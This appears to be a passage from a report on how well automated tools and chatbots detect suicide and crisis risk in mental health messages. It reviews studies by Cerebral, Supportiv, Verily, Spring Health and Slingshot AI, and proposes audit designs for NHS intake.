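Cerebral, an American telehealth company, lets patients send messages to their care team. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company's researchers and others searched these messages for signs of suicide, self-harm, violence towards others and domestic abuse. A filter first picked out messages containing any of about 275 words and phrases. A statistical model then estimated how likely each of these messages was to indicate a crisis, and the system sent the likely ones to a team of crisis specialists. The designers treated a missed crisis as 20 times worse than a false alarm.

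In October 2022 the system processed 102,471 messages. Its sensitivity was 97.5%, and 66% of the messages it flagged were real crises. The specialists typically dealt with a flagged message 8 to 13 minutes after the patient sent it, compared with more than nine hours before the system existed.

The response time is more reliable than the sensitivity. The researchers counted a missed crisis only if staff noticed it during their normal work, and assumed that every other unflagged message was harmless. Staff at Cerebral did read the unflagged messages, which limits verification bias but does not remove it. The paper also gives conflicting counts of the crisis messages that the filter stopped, with four in the text and 28 in a table. The higher count would reduce the sensitivity to about 93%. The filter lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist", which are nearly as indirect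 as Dana's remark.

The low rate of false alarms probably would not carry over to NHS intake. Many messages to Cerebral were about routine matters such as appointments and medication. The researchers had earlier tested the model on 481 harder messages, all containing a phrase from the filter. Many of the non-crisis messages in that set came from patients who reported a crisis within the following week. The model caught 99% of the crises but also flagged 88% of the other messages. Nearly everyone who refers themselves to NHS Talking Therapies describes distress, so what they write is more like the harder messages.

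Supportiv, another American company, runs small online support groups, each with a trained moderator. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026) analysed its chats from 2024. Software alerted moderators to possible suicidal thoughts, but moderators also followed every conversation and could act without an alert.

| | Moderator identified risk | Moderator did not |
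|---|---|---|
| Software raised a flag | 12,602 | 14,735 |
| Software raised no flag | 1,799 | 140,666 |

Assuming the moderators were always right, the software had a sensitivity of 87.5%, and 46% of its flags were correct. When someone was actively suicidal, the moderator asked about it an average of 71 seconds after the alert.

The NHS evaluations have no count like the 1,799 chats in the bottom row. Supportiv has one because moderators were also watching the conversations that the software didn't flag. The count is still probably too low. The software usually raised its flag before the moderator acted, so moderators may have relied on it, and nobody counted the chats in which both missed the risk. All the authors are current or former Supportiv employees.

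### Invented cases with a known answer

Developers can also test software on invented messages before any patient uses it. The result then depends on who decided the right answers and how hard the messages are.

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter made by Verily, a health technology company. They used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of them crisis messages, and two clinicians labelled each one. The clinicians agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99, where 0 is no agreement beyond chance and 1 is complete agreement. The filter caught 99.0% of the crisis messages and passed 99.2% of the others.

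The test was easy for both the clinicians and the filter, because about 91% of the crisis messages expressed the risk explicitly and the non-crisis messages were about matters such as insurance, test results and diet. A second test is a better guide to intake because it used 794 messages written by people, from a dataset published by the chipmaker NVIDIA. The filter still caught 98.2% of the crises, but it wrongly flagged 14.1% of the other messages. If 2% of messages were crises, only about 12% of its flags would be right at that rate of false alarms, compared with 72% at the rate in the easier test. Nelson and colleagues conclude that a human must review the alerts.

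Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues tested a harder judgement in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (a preprint from April 2026, since revised). They asked 15 general-purpose chatbots how soon the person in each of 112 invented cases needed help: routinely, within a week, within 24 to 48 hours, or immediately. Two psychiatrists chose the combinations of problem and risk, a language model wrote a case at each level of urgency, and one of the psychiatrists checked every case. Fifty other clinicians then rated the cases independently, with five to eight rating each one.

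The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time recommending help within 24 to 48 hours. They often recognised that the person was deteriorating, but gave the absence of active suicidal intent as a reason not to treat the case as an emergency. An intake tool that gave too much weight to an item 9 score of 0 would underestimate urgency in the same way.

Of the chatbots' errors, 97% overstated the urgency. They did worst on cases that needed help within a week, rating only 20% of them correctly, which is worse than guessing. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), a review of 11 studies, similarly reports that chatbots matched experts at the extremes of suicide risk but not in between.

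These error rates do not apply to Limbic Access or Wysa's tool, which are different products. The test was easier than intake in one respect, because each message contained every fact needed to judge the case, usually in more than 500 words, whereas Dana wrote one sentence.

VERA-MH, an open-source test developed by the American mental health company Spring Health, measures how a chatbot responds during the conversation itself. A language model plays a person who may be suicidal, the chatbot responds, and another language model scores the chatbot on whether it notices the risk, asks about it, directs the person to human help, is supportive and stays within its limits. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked this scoring against clinicians' ratings in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Three of the company's clinicians independently rated each of 90 conversations, and the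 majority rating was used as the standard.

On a scale similar to kappa, clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the main automated scorer agreed with their majority view at 0.81. But the four language models tested as scorers detected only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful, so a chatbot could pass the automated test despite some dangerous replies.

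VERA-MH measures how a chatbot behaves, not how accurately it identifies people at risk. It would become more relevant to NHS intake if a language model began asking the questions. In half of the conversations, the main scorer found that the chatbot failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Services could also use the scoring guide to review their clinicians. Bentley and colleagues count a question that invites the answer "no" as potentially very harmful, and a reviewer could apply the same standard to a PWP's recorded assessments.

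### How far clinicians agree with one another

Agreement between the people who set the standard depended heavily on what they had to judge.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Whether a message showed a crisis | Kappa 0.99 |
| Swaminathan and colleagues | Whether a message needed a crisis specialist's attention | 93% of 300 messages |
| Bentley and colleagues | How safely a chatbot had responded | 0.77 on a scale similar to kappa |
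| Weilnhammer and colleagues | How soon the person needed help | 63% of pairs of ratings, kappa 0.50 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, and the raters at Cerebral were trained staff supervised by crisis specialists. Still, people agreed much more on whether a message mentioned suicide than on how quickly somebody should respond. When two experienced clinicians disagreed in the VERA-MH study, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

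An NHS risk flag involves both judgements. Clinicians should be able to agree on whether Dana wrote something worrying, but they may disagree about whether to call her tonight or on Wednesday. If a tool that decides whom to call the same day matched one clinician's decisions 95% of the time, it might only have learned that clinician's habits.

### Searching the conversations that nobody flagged

The most useful design for measuring missed risk comes from a study of a chatbot that offers support, not intake. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. Ash has a separate safety classifier, a program that checks for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The researchers had a language model review 20,000 random conversations from September and December 2025, reading each one four times. Clinicians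 then read 344 conversations that the model had labeled risky but the classifier had not flagged.

They confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 of them. Ash itself had given crisis information in 77 of the 80, and the other three all involved self-harm. The classifier had flagged another 456 of the conversations that the model considered risky. If all 456 were genuine cases, the classifier caught 85% of the known cases, and if only half were, it caught 74%.

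An earlier version of *Beyond Simulations* acknowledged that the true number of failures could be higher, because clinicians had read only conversations that the language model flagged. For the later version, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations, without knowing how the software had classified them. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis information in all six.

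Stamatis and colleagues calculate from this that Ash failed to give crisis information to someone who needed it in at most 0.5% of conversations. That percentage is of all conversations, and only 1% of them contained any risk. Ash got all six cases right, but six are too few to rule out that it fails almost half of the people who need crisis information.

An NHS service could do the part of this audit that takes the least staff time with referrals it already holds. Clinicians would read a random sample of unflagged referrals without seeing the chatbot's report. At the average speed that Limbic's browser extension recorded, one person could read 1,000 referrals in about 31 hours, whereas 1,000 ten-minute calls would take 167 hours. The clinicians would find most of the remarks like Dana's that the software had overlooked, but not patients at risk who had typed nothing worrying, so the service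 would still have to telephone some new patients.

Running a second program over the unflagged referrals would help staff decide whom to call. In the invented service, 30 of the 9,400 unflagged people are at serious risk. Suppose the second program picks 400 people, including 20 of those 30, and clinicians call all 400 along with 600 others chosen at random.

| | 1,000 random calls | 400 targeted and 600 random calls |
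|---|---|---|
| People at serious risk whom clinicians find | About 3 | At least 20 |
| Lowest plausible sensitivity of the chatbot | 70% | 72% |

The second figure assumes that none of the 600 random calls finds anyone at risk, which would happen about half the time. The two methods provide similar reassurance about the chatbot, but with the second, clinicians find at least 20 people in danger instead of about three, and the service can use those cases to learn what its chatbot misses. It would still need the random calls, because the second program may miss the same kinds of people as the chatbot.

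Mistakes by the clinicians making the calls can badly distort such an audit, because so few unflagged people are at serious risk. Among 1,000 unflagged people called at random, about three would be at serious risk. If the clinicians wrongly judged 1% of the rest to be at serious risk, they would record about ten extra cases, and the chatbot would appear to miss more than four times as many people as it does. A second clinician should therefore promptly make a blind assessment of everyone the first judges to be at serious risk.
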